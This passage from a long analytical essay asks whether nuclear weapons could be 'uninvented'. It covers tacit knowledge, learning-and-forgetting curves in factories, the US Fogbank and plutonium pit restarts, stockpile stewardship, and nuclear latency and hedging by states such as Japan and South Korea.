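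Machines can take over work that once needed a skilled person. Dennis gives an example from biology in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal that presents only the writer's own views. When scientists first learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine. During a long pause in weapons work, the old designers would die, but ordinary computers, furnaces and machine tools would keep improving and could replace some of the lost skill, even though their makers had no intention of helping anyone build a bomb.

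A weapons program needs people who can use its equipment. By 1991, after roughly fifteen years of work, Iraq had bought computer programs, vacuum furnaces and high-speed cameras but still had no finished bomb design. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled staff, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's plutonium.

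Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" for a new nuclear programme and won't stop it. The programme will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This delay is useful to an intelligence agency because it gives diplomats time to act. Dennis's conclusion also suggests watching for people as well as materials. Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report and later commentary which suggested that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators, and treats this as an attempt to buy skill directly.

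This is a more modest claim than saying the bomb can be uninvented, and the history supports it better. But Dennis is writing about countries that have never had the bomb. A country that had given it up might have more to build on, such as old test results, parts to examine and a few elderly experts.

The number of those experts would be a poor measure of what the country still knew. MacKenzie describes designers' judgment as collective. Younger designers take their results to senior ones for review, and no American design goes into production without a great deal of such review. A country could therefore keep good people in every specialty and still lose their habit of working together.

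Skill can also change without disappearing. MacKenzie thought the existing weapons laboratories might end up maintaining old weapons and designing no new ones. People who did that work for years would probably get better at running simulations and inspecting ageing parts, but they might not learn the skills needed to design a new weapon.

### Crude bombs and refined warheads

The hardest objection for MacKenzie and Spinardi was that all the well-documented programmes had been more elaborate than necessary, because each government wanted its first bomb to lead to a larger and better arsenal. A state or terrorist group that already had fissile material might settle for a much cruder weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that such a group could make a workable weapon with ordinary tools and public information. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen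 bomb, dismissed the idea that anyone could do this secretly in a garage.

Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still concluded that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. It said they would need people who knew several fields thoroughly, and that the chemistry and metalwork would probably go wrong without someone experienced in that kind of work. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie could not rule out a low-skill route. The three physicists at Livermore in the 1960s had already shown that newcomers could at least produce a plausible design.

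Two years after the original article, MacKenzie drew the distinction more sharply in *Wasting Assets*, an essay for the London Review of Books. A government can have reasonable confidence in a simple atomic bomb without exploding one. Sticky tape was good enough for a big British bomb but wouldn't be good enough for a warhead small enough to fit on a long-range missile. Most modern warheads are small because of boosting, in which designers put a little tritium and deuterium gas into the core to make the explosion more efficient. They can't work out the details of boosting from theory alone, and as a weapon becomes more complicated, they have less room for error and need more tests.

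Hiding a few modern warheads would not solve the problem for long, because half of the tritium that boosts their explosions decays in just over twelve years. MacKenzie estimated that a warhead whose boosting had failed might explode with less than 1% of its intended force. Someone would have to keep replacing the gas, which requires a supply of tritium and people who know how to handle it.

The claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented is weak for crude bombs, because too much of the necessary skill exists in other industries and a crude bomb can tolerate too many mistakes. The claim is much stronger for a refined arsenal. After two generations without practice, a state would probably have to develop boosted missile warheads again, with tests that other countries could detect. It might still have a simple, heavy bomb well before those warheads were ready, which would be enough for some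 purposes.

### Confidence without tests

A country can also lose knowledge while it still has its weapons. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Staff who remembered that period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people increasingly trusted their computer programs, especially as some of the senior designers left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how tritium decay affects a weapon. For a while nobody knew how many of the country's weapons were affected.

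The codes are far better now, but they also produce far better pictures, and MacKenzie expected a permanent test ban to increase people's trust in them. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One said the scary part was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons.

That remark changes what uninvention might look like. During the pause after 1958, the designers surprisingly became more confident as they lost touch with the evidence. A government could go on believing in its arsenal for years after the people who could judge it had gone. This version of the argument has the best support, because the effect has already occurred on a small scale and doesn't depend on anyone disarming. The weapons would not necessarily fail, but fewer people would be able to tell whether they worked.

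Some plans for a world without nuclear weapons face the same doubt because they rely on "virtual deterrence", in which disarmed states discourage each other from cheating because each could rebuild its arsenal. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning from the writer Ford that weapons design can be terribly hard to relearn after a long absence. A government relying on its old blueprints might discover this during a crisis, when it had little time to respond.

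Another school of thought considers uninvention irrelevant. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people abandon technologies when they stop being useful, without having to forget them. Teller once proposed using hydrogen bombs to melt Arctic ice and dig seaports. The idea is still in the libraries, but nobody acts on it. This is a fair point about why governments give technologies up, but abandoning a technology offers little protection if a government changes its mind.

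MacKenzie and Spinardi thought loss of skill would have to be combined with tight control of fissile material and with changes that gave states less reason to want the bomb. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. If a state had to both relearn the skills and make new fissile material, they thought the effort might be large enough for other countries to notice before it succeeded.

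## How fast unused know-how fades and what it costs to get back

MacKenzie and Spinardi's estimate of two generations was a judgment, because no weapons programme has been idle that long. Economists have measured forgetting over months and years, using records of what each unit cost in factories that made the same product many times.

### A formula for forgetting

Factories usually get cheaper with practice. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of making one more unit depends on the factory's experience, K:

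unit cost = a × K^(−b)

Here a is a constant, and b determines how much practice helps. With b = 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the unit cost by about 20%.

The older version of the model counted every unit the factory had ever made, so experience could only grow. To allow for forgetting, economists let some of it fade each month:

K(t) = r × K(t−1) + output(t)

K(t) is the factory's experience in month t, and r is the share of the previous month's experience that it keeps. If r is 0.96, the factory loses 4% of its experience each month and has to keep producing to replace it. At a constant rate of output, its experience levels off at 25 months' worth of production, because the 4% it loses each month then equals the one month's worth it gains.

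If production stops, the factory has 0.96^12, or 61%, of its experience left after one year and 0.96^60, or about 9%, after five. If it then reopens, the first units cost 0.086^(−0.32), or about 2.2, times as much as before.

Under the same formula, much of the extra cost disappears quickly. If the factory returns to its old rate of output on the first day, the cost falls to about 1.5 times the old level after six months and 1.3 times after a year. A real factory would probably take longer, since it would have to hire people and make fewer units at first.

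The formula gives a finite cost for any amount of experience above zero, so it assumes that forgetting adds expense and delay but doesn't make production impossible. It also treats experience as a single quantity that fades evenly, whereas a factory might retain nearly all its know-how and still fail because one step is missing.

### Liberty ships and airliners

The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that production knowledge faded rapidly, so total past output greatly overstated how much knowledge remained. A summary by the researcher César Hidalgo, which kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month.

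*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), by the economist Peter Thompson, found much less forgetting than earlier work on the same ships. Thompson built a new dataset from original records in the US National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in what the yards were building. The resulting rates of forgetting "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives them as 3% to 6% a month.

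The shipyards may also have learned less than people thought. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson found that estimates of learning changed once they included the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the measured productivity gain also came at the expense of the ships' quality. Because new equipment and lower standards can look like learning, it is harder to work out how much a yard later forgot.

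In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied how much labour went into each Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. When Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, the labour needed per plane rose, whereas an ordinary learning curve would have shown it falling. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next, which is the figure used in the worked example.

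Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed this explanation, as Clement (2011) reported in *Is forgetting a problem?* Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew that production lines also slow down when parts run short, or when airlines ask for parts from unfinished planes to repair planes they already own. Once the three economists accounted for such disruptions, their model closely matched the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, but they still found a much smaller role for forgetting than earlier studies had.

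They also looked at strikes, when production workers lose practice but supervisors and managers stay. Costs at both companies rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. This suggests that a factory can lose its production workers for a while without losing much knowledge if its supervisors and managers stay. These strikes provide little evidence about what happens when a factory closes for ten years and loses its managers too.

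The table applies the formula to the competing estimates, with b = 0.32 throughout.

| Experience kept each month | Source of the estimate | Left after one year | Unit cost on restarting after one year | Unit cost on restarting after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Thompson, slower forgetting | 69% | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 96% | Benkard | 61% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 94% | Thompson, faster forgetting | 48% | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
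| 85% | Argote and colleagues, slower forgetting | 14% | 1.9 times | 23 times |
| 75% | Argote and colleagues, faster forgetting | 3% | 3.0 times | 250 times |

Extended over five years, the fastest wartime rates imply that a reopening shipyard would pay 250 times as much for a ship, which is hard to believe. Those rates may be right for a busy yard from month to month, but they can't continue for years, presumably because some knowledge fades quickly while drawings, tools and general engineering skill last. The slower rates give more sensible results, but they also come from factories that were still open, and no study here measured a complete five-year stop.

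### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons complex has carried out several restarts, one of which involved a material called Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the complex, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, but won't say what the material is or does.

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Production ended in the 1990s. By the time the NNSA's refurbishment began in 2000, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the plant had dismantled the facilities apart from a small pilot line.

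The NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks in the programme and planned sensibly for it. The agency would build a new facility by March 2005, leaving about two years to relearn the process before production had to start. In the meantime, staff would practise on the pilot line and scientists would look for a substitute that was easier to make.

Each part of the plan went wrong. The new facility, the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in 30 years, opened about a year late. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and it disagreed with the NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the construction and couldn't settle the argument. Staff on the pilot line discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than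 planned because the NNSA had moved money to other warheads. The NNSA dropped the substitute early because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but this didn't solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. That was roughly 2% of the refurbishment programme's budget of about $3.1 billion.

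A 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained the technical problem, and NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* recommended it for its account of an impurity. According to a popular retelling by Historic Mysteries, the original Fogbank needed an impurity to work. The new facility cleaned its ingredients by modern methods, which removed the substance that produced the impurity. Once the scientists understood this, they could control the material's quality better than the original makers, who hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

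If that account is right, better records might not have helped, because nobody in the 1980s would have thought to record the impurity. The retired staff couldn't have explained it, although they might have objected to a change in the cleaning process. A production line that keeps running preserves even the details its operators don't understand, as long as nobody changes them.

People disagreed about what had caused the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that it appeared to confirm long-standing fears that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reductions, replied that GAO had found terrible management and no lack of technical expertise. The NNSA insisted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), which the same group reproduced, that it had not lost the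 recipe, but accepted that retirements had complicated the work. But TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the Los Alamos article described the loss of virtually all the institutional knowledge about the material.

This argument was partly about money and policy. NukeWatch noted that people had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue that the United States could no longer reproduce its old warheads and should therefore design new ones.

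GAO's evidence supports both explanations. The agency had lost knowledge and needed about two years of practice to recover it, and poor management then used up one of those years. GAO pointed out that the facility's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. Staff could relearn full-scale production only on a working plant, so every month of late construction also delayed the relearning. As in the invented example where training has to follow construction, the two periods add together.

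### Plutonium pits

The United States also stopped making pits, the plutonium cores of its nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in today's arsenal between 1952 and 1989, and at its peak it produced more than a thousand a year. Production stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations, and never resumed there.

Ritchie describes the closure as one of several breakdowns in the complex. It left the government little choice but to end production of the W88, another submarine warhead. Officials estimated at the time that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Y-12 stopped processing uranium parts in 1994 because of safety violations and didn't restart until the late 1990s. Repair backlogs grew at ageing sites, and the government didn't build the new plants it needed for pits and tritium.

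Many records of pit production survived. In *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (2020), Katharine Coggeshall of Los Alamos describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings in a Denver vault. The United States also had thousands of finished pits to examine, and Los Alamos had its own plutonium facility and staff who had worked with the metal for decades.

Even so, Los Alamos didn't make a pit that it considered good enough to certify until 2003, and the first new one certified for the stockpile followed in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped. Los Alamos made about 30 pits for the W88 over the next few years and then paused again. In October 2024 the NNSA announced the first pit certified for a newer warhead, the W87-1. Federal law calls for at least 80 pits a year by 2030, but the NNSA has said it won't reach that rate in time. In 2026, 37 years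 after the closure, the country was still rebuilding the capacity to make pits in quantity.

These dates don't show how long it takes to relearn the craft. For most of the period the government had more pits than it needed and felt no urgency. It also had to make new ones under much stricter safety and environmental rules than Rocky Flats had followed. Going from a few pits to 80 a year mainly requires buildings, equipment and trained workers. A government that wanted ten pits and was willing to cut corners could probably have made them much sooner.

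### Keeping skills alive without testing

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Managers then had to preserve the skills of designers who would no longer see their weapons explode. The government created stockpile stewardship, a programme that studies ageing warheads, repairs them and certifies that they still work, without nuclear tests. The programme funded large experimental machines at the weapons laboratories and some of the world's most powerful computers. The government also hoped this work would attract new scientists and keep them able to design weapons.

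Stewardship keeps output in the formula above zero. A factory working at a tenth of its old rate eventually settles at a tenth of its old experience. With r = 0.96, a closed factory takes a little under five years to fall to that level, so staying open through a short gap brings little benefit for the expense. After ten years, though, the closed factory has less than 1% of its experience left, and its first units cost nearly five times as much as before, compared with about twice as much at the factory working at a tenth of its old rate. A small amount of continuous work is therefore most useful when nobody knows how long the pause will last.

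That assumes the work exercises the same skills. Refurbishing a warhead gives practice in making parts, as producing Fogbank eventually did, but much less in designing a new weapon. Official reviews in the 1990s, which Ritchie cites, found that weapons staff had few chances to use the full range of design and production skills, and that the laboratories struggled to attract and keep senior people.

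Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that neither the working environment nor the data systems at the Livermore laboratory did enough to pass on unwritten skill. Buffett wrote this as a student at the US Air War College, so it is less authoritative than an official review. Buffett contrasted the laboratory with the civil nuclear power industry, which had held international conferences on preserving knowledge since 2005. Germany's radiation protection office, however, was short of experts during the country's phase-out of nuclear power, while it still had to keep the remaining reactors safe. A disarmed state that relied on its civil industry to preserve nuclear skills might find them fading there too.

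The laboratories take the problem seriously. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to knowledge, with articles on its archives and on new ways of teaching weapons work. But these efforts don't show how good a new designer would be.

Nuclear testing is a better check on whether a state can keep an unused skill in reserve, because the government set a deadline for resuming it. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. Staff at the Nevada test site ran training exercises, and managers kept a list of retirees they could call back. In 2017 the department estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months, one with full instruments 24 to 36 months, and one to develop a new capability 60 months.

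A 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie discusses, concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines. The test teams had dispersed, and most of the equipment was no longer used. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". One reason is that a test requires many specialties. The Air Force officer Geoffrey Steeves counted 15, including drilling, sealing the shaft, timing the explosion and analysing the debris. Annual exercises can maintain some of these skills without showing whether all the specialists could still work together.

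Hopkins's assessment fits a fully instrumented test better than a simple one. Measuring an explosion precisely takes far more of this expertise than setting it off, and a government that only wanted to prove it had a working bomb could skip much of the measurement. Ritchie still reasonably concludes that if a rich nuclear power with an official readiness programme lost much of its ability to test, a disarmed state would find it very hard to stay permanently ready to rearm.

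### Exact copies and rich owners

The American cases may overstate the difficulty of rebuilding because the NNSA was trying to reproduce old weapons exactly. Without nuclear tests, it had no simple way to prove a changed part would work. The Navy wanted the original Fogbank because warheads containing it had passed nuclear tests, and in 2000 computer models weren't good enough to show a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models had improved, and Los Alamos expected to certify a substitute by the end of 2009. A state that could test, or that would accept some doubt about its weapons, could have switched to the easier substitute years earlier.

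Outdated requirements can also create unnecessary work. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, the NNSA tried to develop a new material to meet a military requirement from the 1960s. The armed forces no longer needed the bomb to meet it, but they took about four years to tell the NNSA and change the requirement. The attempt to make the new material failed. According to GAO, the NNSA kept to its schedule only because of the relaxed requirement, a large cut in the number of bombs, and a supply of the original material from retired bombs.

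That supply of old parts is also one reason the American cases may understate the difficulty. The United States had retired bombs to take apart, a pilot line for Fogbank, three weapons laboratories and billions of dollars a year. Its complex never closed, and the gap in Fogbank production lasted roughly 15 years, far less than two generations. Even so, GAO found in 2000 that an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, was about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because neglected production plants were hard to restart. A disarmed state would have to fill many such gaps at once, with fewer experts and perhaps no old weapons to copy.

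## States that keep the ability to build a bomb without building one

More than twenty states have had plants or laboratories able to produce fissile material but have never built a weapon. Because no established nuclear power has disarmed, their history is the closest available evidence on how a disarmed state might behave and how its rivals might treat it.

### Plants are easier to see than plans

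In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite (2002) placed nuclear hedging, the deliberate form of latency, between pursuing a bomb and giving up the pursuit. Levite wanted to explain why 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true. Many governments had held back or reversed course, and Levite thought this was mainly because the United States had created a political climate that encouraged them to. Some of them might start again if conditions changed.

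Scholars used to classify states as either nuclear or non-nuclear. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes how newer research places them on a spectrum instead. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define a threshold state, near the top of that spectrum, as one that could make at least one nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They reserve "latency" for capability that a state has built up without wanting a weapons option. Other writers use the term for the ability itself, whatever the motive, so they can apply it without knowing a government's intentions.

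Observers measure latency mainly by fissile material, which is both the main bottleneck and the easiest part to count. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a first bomb. Once inspectors know a plant's capacity, they can calculate how long it would take to produce that much.

Intentions are harder to judge, because a government that wants secure fuel for its power stations may order the same enrichment plant as one that wants a bomb option. A commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2026) pointed out that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, which gives other countries a good commercial reason to enrich their own uranium. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that analysts had often seen a weapons programme where a state had little or no desire for weapons, because they never seriously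 considered other motives.

Foreign intelligence services may also find no secret decision to build a bomb, because a hedging government has, by definition, not yet made one. Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s were explicit that they wanted to reach the threshold. But as Levite and Dalton explain, stopping there appeals to leaders partly because they can put off the choice and plausibly deny having made it.

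### What a list of plants leaves out

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach measured states' latent ability to build a bomb by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The public version of Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) lists 253 such plants built between 1939 and 2012. For each plant, it records the country, process and dates, whether the plant had foreign help or a military purpose, and whether its owner may have built it in secret.

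Fuhrmann later worked with nuclear engineers at Texas A&M University and an American national laboratory to check and extend the list. In a talk about the resulting book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann put the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries, ranging from laboratory scale to commercial plants. Only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann couldn't promise the list was complete, but a declassified CIA survey from the 1970s helped confirm the older sites, so any missing sites are more likely to be recent.

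Counting plants makes sense because they take a long time to build. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment and seven have succeeded, according to the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024). Those seven took an average of ten years to get a demonstration plant working and fifteen to build a large one.

But the list covers buildings and has no column for people or weapon designs. It therefore omits expertise and tacit knowledge, which Pilat (2014) included in the definition of latency in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*. Levite and Dalton say a state at the threshold needs four things besides fissile material: the skill to turn the material into a warhead, a way to deliver it, a military able to look after and use it, and a strategy for the whole enterprise.

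Belgium operated a reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974. By the early 1980s it no longer had an active programme, while Argentina did, yet Fuhrmann thinks Belgium could plausibly have beaten Argentina in a race to build a bomb. Foreign governments worried about Argentina and not Belgium. The number of working plants is therefore a fairly good guide to what alarms a state's rivals, but a poorer guide to how fast the state could build a bomb.

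A measure of latent capability that counts only facilities would be least accurate for a former nuclear power. A state at level 5 on VERTIC's scale, with every nuclear facility gone, would score the same as a country that had never had a nuclear programme, even if the former nuclear power still employed hundreds of weapons engineers.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has been able to separate plutonium from reactor fuel since the 1970s, and it has tonnes of the separated metal. By the IAEA's measure, one tonne is enough for 125 first-generation bombs. In his speech *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, the former American diplomat Christopher Ford (2024) noted the stockpile and hoped that it gave China pause.

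Estimates of how soon Japan could have its first bomb differ by a factor of four or more. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought in 1999 that Japan could build one within a year. Fuhrmann reports that some analysts consider two years more reasonable, while others suggest less than six months. The phrase "a screwdriver's turn away from a bomb," which journalists sometimes apply to Japan, better suits India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which had finished components and needed only hours or days to assemble them.

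Since Japan already has the plutonium, the disagreement presumably concerns the remaining work of designing the device, making the explosives, and assembling a team that has never done either. Japan is a real case in which the time needed to build a bomb depends on knowledge and no longer on facilities.

Analysts also disagree about whether Japan is hedging. Fuhrmann counts it among the states that have adopted the policy. Two former defence ministers have described its nuclear capability as a deterrent, and an unnamed defence official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, Japan would begin the process of building nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton, however, see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option.

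Japan's official policy is not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced these three non-nuclear principles in 1967, and parliament endorsed them in 1971. Sanae Takaichi, the current prime minister, long argued for changing the ban on entry before she took office. Her government plans to revise Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026. In October Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld the principles but that their wording was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relied on the Nikkei newspaper.

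In November, Jiji's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that Japan's government was considering an emergency exception to its ban on bringing in nuclear weapons, while keeping all three non-nuclear principles. The idea dates from 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that a government might have to decide whether to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons make a temporary port call. On 4 December, CCTV News' *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026) reported that an expert panel would probably favour keeping the principles but note that some people wanted to discuss the ban on entry. The government hopes to finish revising its three security documents by 18 December.

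This argument is about American weapons, so its outcome won't change Japan's plants, plutonium or engineers. Atsuko Higashino of the University of Tsukuba thinks deterrence doesn't require the change and wanted the issue left out of the revision (*Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says*, The Japan Times, 2026). *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for China's state news agency, describes an exception as the easiest first step towards Japan's nuclear ambitions. That reads a lot into a rule about port calls, but it has some basis, because people close to Takaichi have said that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons.

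Nuclear-powered submarines might affect Japan's latency more directly. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, supports discussing them, according to Xinhua's *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026). International rules let a state exempt fissile material from ordinary inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors, and Levite and Dalton expect that exemption to make the threshold easier to reach. Its effect in Japan would depend on the type of fuel and who supplied it.

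Many South Korean politicians and some former officials want their country to develop "nuclear latency". Levite and Dalton note that these advocates explicitly mean the capability to make weapons. Levite's term for such a policy is "hedging". Several American allies have begun similar discussions because they fear that Washington will abandon its security commitments.

In the 1970s, South Korea sought French help with a reprocessing plant intended for civil use. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote in a cable that the whole range of security and political relations between the United States and South Korea was at stake. The episode suggests that an ally that builds such a plant to feel less dependent on American protection may weaken that protection before the plant is finished.

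### How a bomb that doesn't exist might deter

Fuhrmann identifies three ways in which a state could use an unbuilt weapon to influence others.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build the bomb if a rival does something the state wants to prevent. The rival's punishment would be having to live with another nuclear power. In 1961 President Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Egypt never did, even after Israel built its own.

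In deterrence by delayed attack, a state goes further and threatens to build a bomb and then use it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia might start making a bomb if it were attacked. Such a threat is somewhat plausible because long wars leave time to arm. In Vietnam, for example, Richard Nixon made the first serious American attempt to use nuclear threats about four years after US combat troops arrived.

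The last mechanism, deterrence by doubt, relies on a rival's fear that the state may already have a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a crude bomb by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, wondered whether Iraq might use one against the troops crossing the desert, but the coalition attacked anyway and won by the end of February.

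Delay weakens all of these threats to some degree. A rival has to think further ahead than usual, and may expect to win or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and probably no non-nuclear state today could build a weapon that fast. Latency is therefore least useful against a quick invasion, the danger nuclear weapons are best at preventing. Leaders also care less about consequences that will come after they leave office.

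Carrying out a threat to build a bomb would also hurt the state that made it. Rushing to build one is expensive, invites sanctions, and can be done only once, so rivals may doubt that the state would do it. If they believe the threat, they may attack first. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear plants.

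Fuhrmann concludes that latent deterrence can work only if the stakes are high and rivals know that the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants. These plants shorten the time needed to build a bomb, and because they are expensive and unpopular abroad, having them also shows that the government is serious. High stakes make the threat to build a bomb believable. For example, nobody could have expected Japan to build one because Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in 2006.

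The other condition is restraint. The state must convince its rivals that it will stay non-nuclear if they leave it alone, because a threat to build the bomb is pointless if they expect it to build one anyway. Restraint also gives rivals less reason to attack, but it undermines deterrence by doubt, since a state can't easily reassure others that it has no bomb while letting them suspect that it might.

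### Testing the theory on pairs of rivals

*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), a chapter of the same book, tested the theory statistically. One test covered pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to judge how similar their foreign policies were. It measured whether and how that similarity changed after one of them acquired the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

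A simple comparison of before and after would be misleading, because rivals' votes drift together or apart for many reasons. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to find comparable pairs in which neither state had made such a change, and subtracted their drift. This is the "difference-in-differences" method. With invented numbers, suppose a pair's similarity score rises from 50 to 56 after one state opens a plant, while the score of comparable pairs rises from 50 to 51 over the same years. Then

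estimated effect = (56 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 5 points, or 10% of the original score.

Fuhrmann coded each programme as restrained or as racing to build a bomb. When a restrained programme gained the capability, the rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more similar, and this lasted at least six years. When the programme was racing to build a bomb, their policies became 10% to 32% less similar.

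In the book's other tests, restrained states with these plants also experienced fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies among them eventually hosted more US troops, presumably because Washington wanted to reassure them before they moved closer to a bomb. States that raced to a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

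Whether the plants caused all this is less clear. States choose when to build them, and the choice may depend on how a rivalry is already going. A government might open a civil plant during a thaw, when few object, and the same thaw would bring the two states' votes closer together. A government that feels increasingly threatened might race to a bomb while its relations with the rival worsen for the same reason. Fuhrmann's own history supports the second possibility. China pushed hard for the bomb after a crisis with the United States in 1954–55, and India approved work on nuclear explosives after losing ground to China. Subtracting the drift of comparable pairs removes lasting differences between pairs and trends they share, but not a change in one rivalry that coincides with a new plant.

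The sample may also make latency look safer than it is. Attackers prefer to strike before a nuclear site is operating, partly because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. A state that loses its only important site at that stage, as Syria did in an Israeli raid in 2007, may never be counted as a latent power.

Fuhrmann acknowledges that the coding of restraint is a weak point. The theory concerns what rivals believe about a programme, but the data record what the programme was doing, and even officials in one government can disagree about what it was doing. Fuhrmann began with a mostly statistical project but came to rely more on case studies. UN votes are also an indirect measure of influence, because they show that two rivals have moved closer together but not which of them moved.

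An earlier statistical study by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency by itself brings few security benefits. This does not conflict much with Fuhrmann's finding, since he expects benefits only when a state shows restraint and the stakes are high, and expects them to be small and unreliable even then. Restrained states with a plant have tended to have better relations with their rivals, but how much of the improvement the plant caused is uncertain.

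### If every state were latent

The idea that mutual latency could keep the peace dates back at least to 1946. That year the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, accepted that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. As Ford explains, the report proposed putting similar plants in other countries so that a seizure would bring no lasting advantage.

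Jonathan Schell based a plan for abolition on this kind of virtual deterrence in 1984. The nuclear powers would dismantle every warhead but keep the ability to rearm and retaliate against any state that cheated. Schell compared statesmen to chess players who learn to resign a lost game four moves before checkmate instead of two. With no weapons ready to fire, nobody could launch one by accident or in a panic. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr and others called such a system "virtual nuclear arsenals". Mazarr saw enormous potential in it but admitted the concept was too undeveloped for a final verdict.

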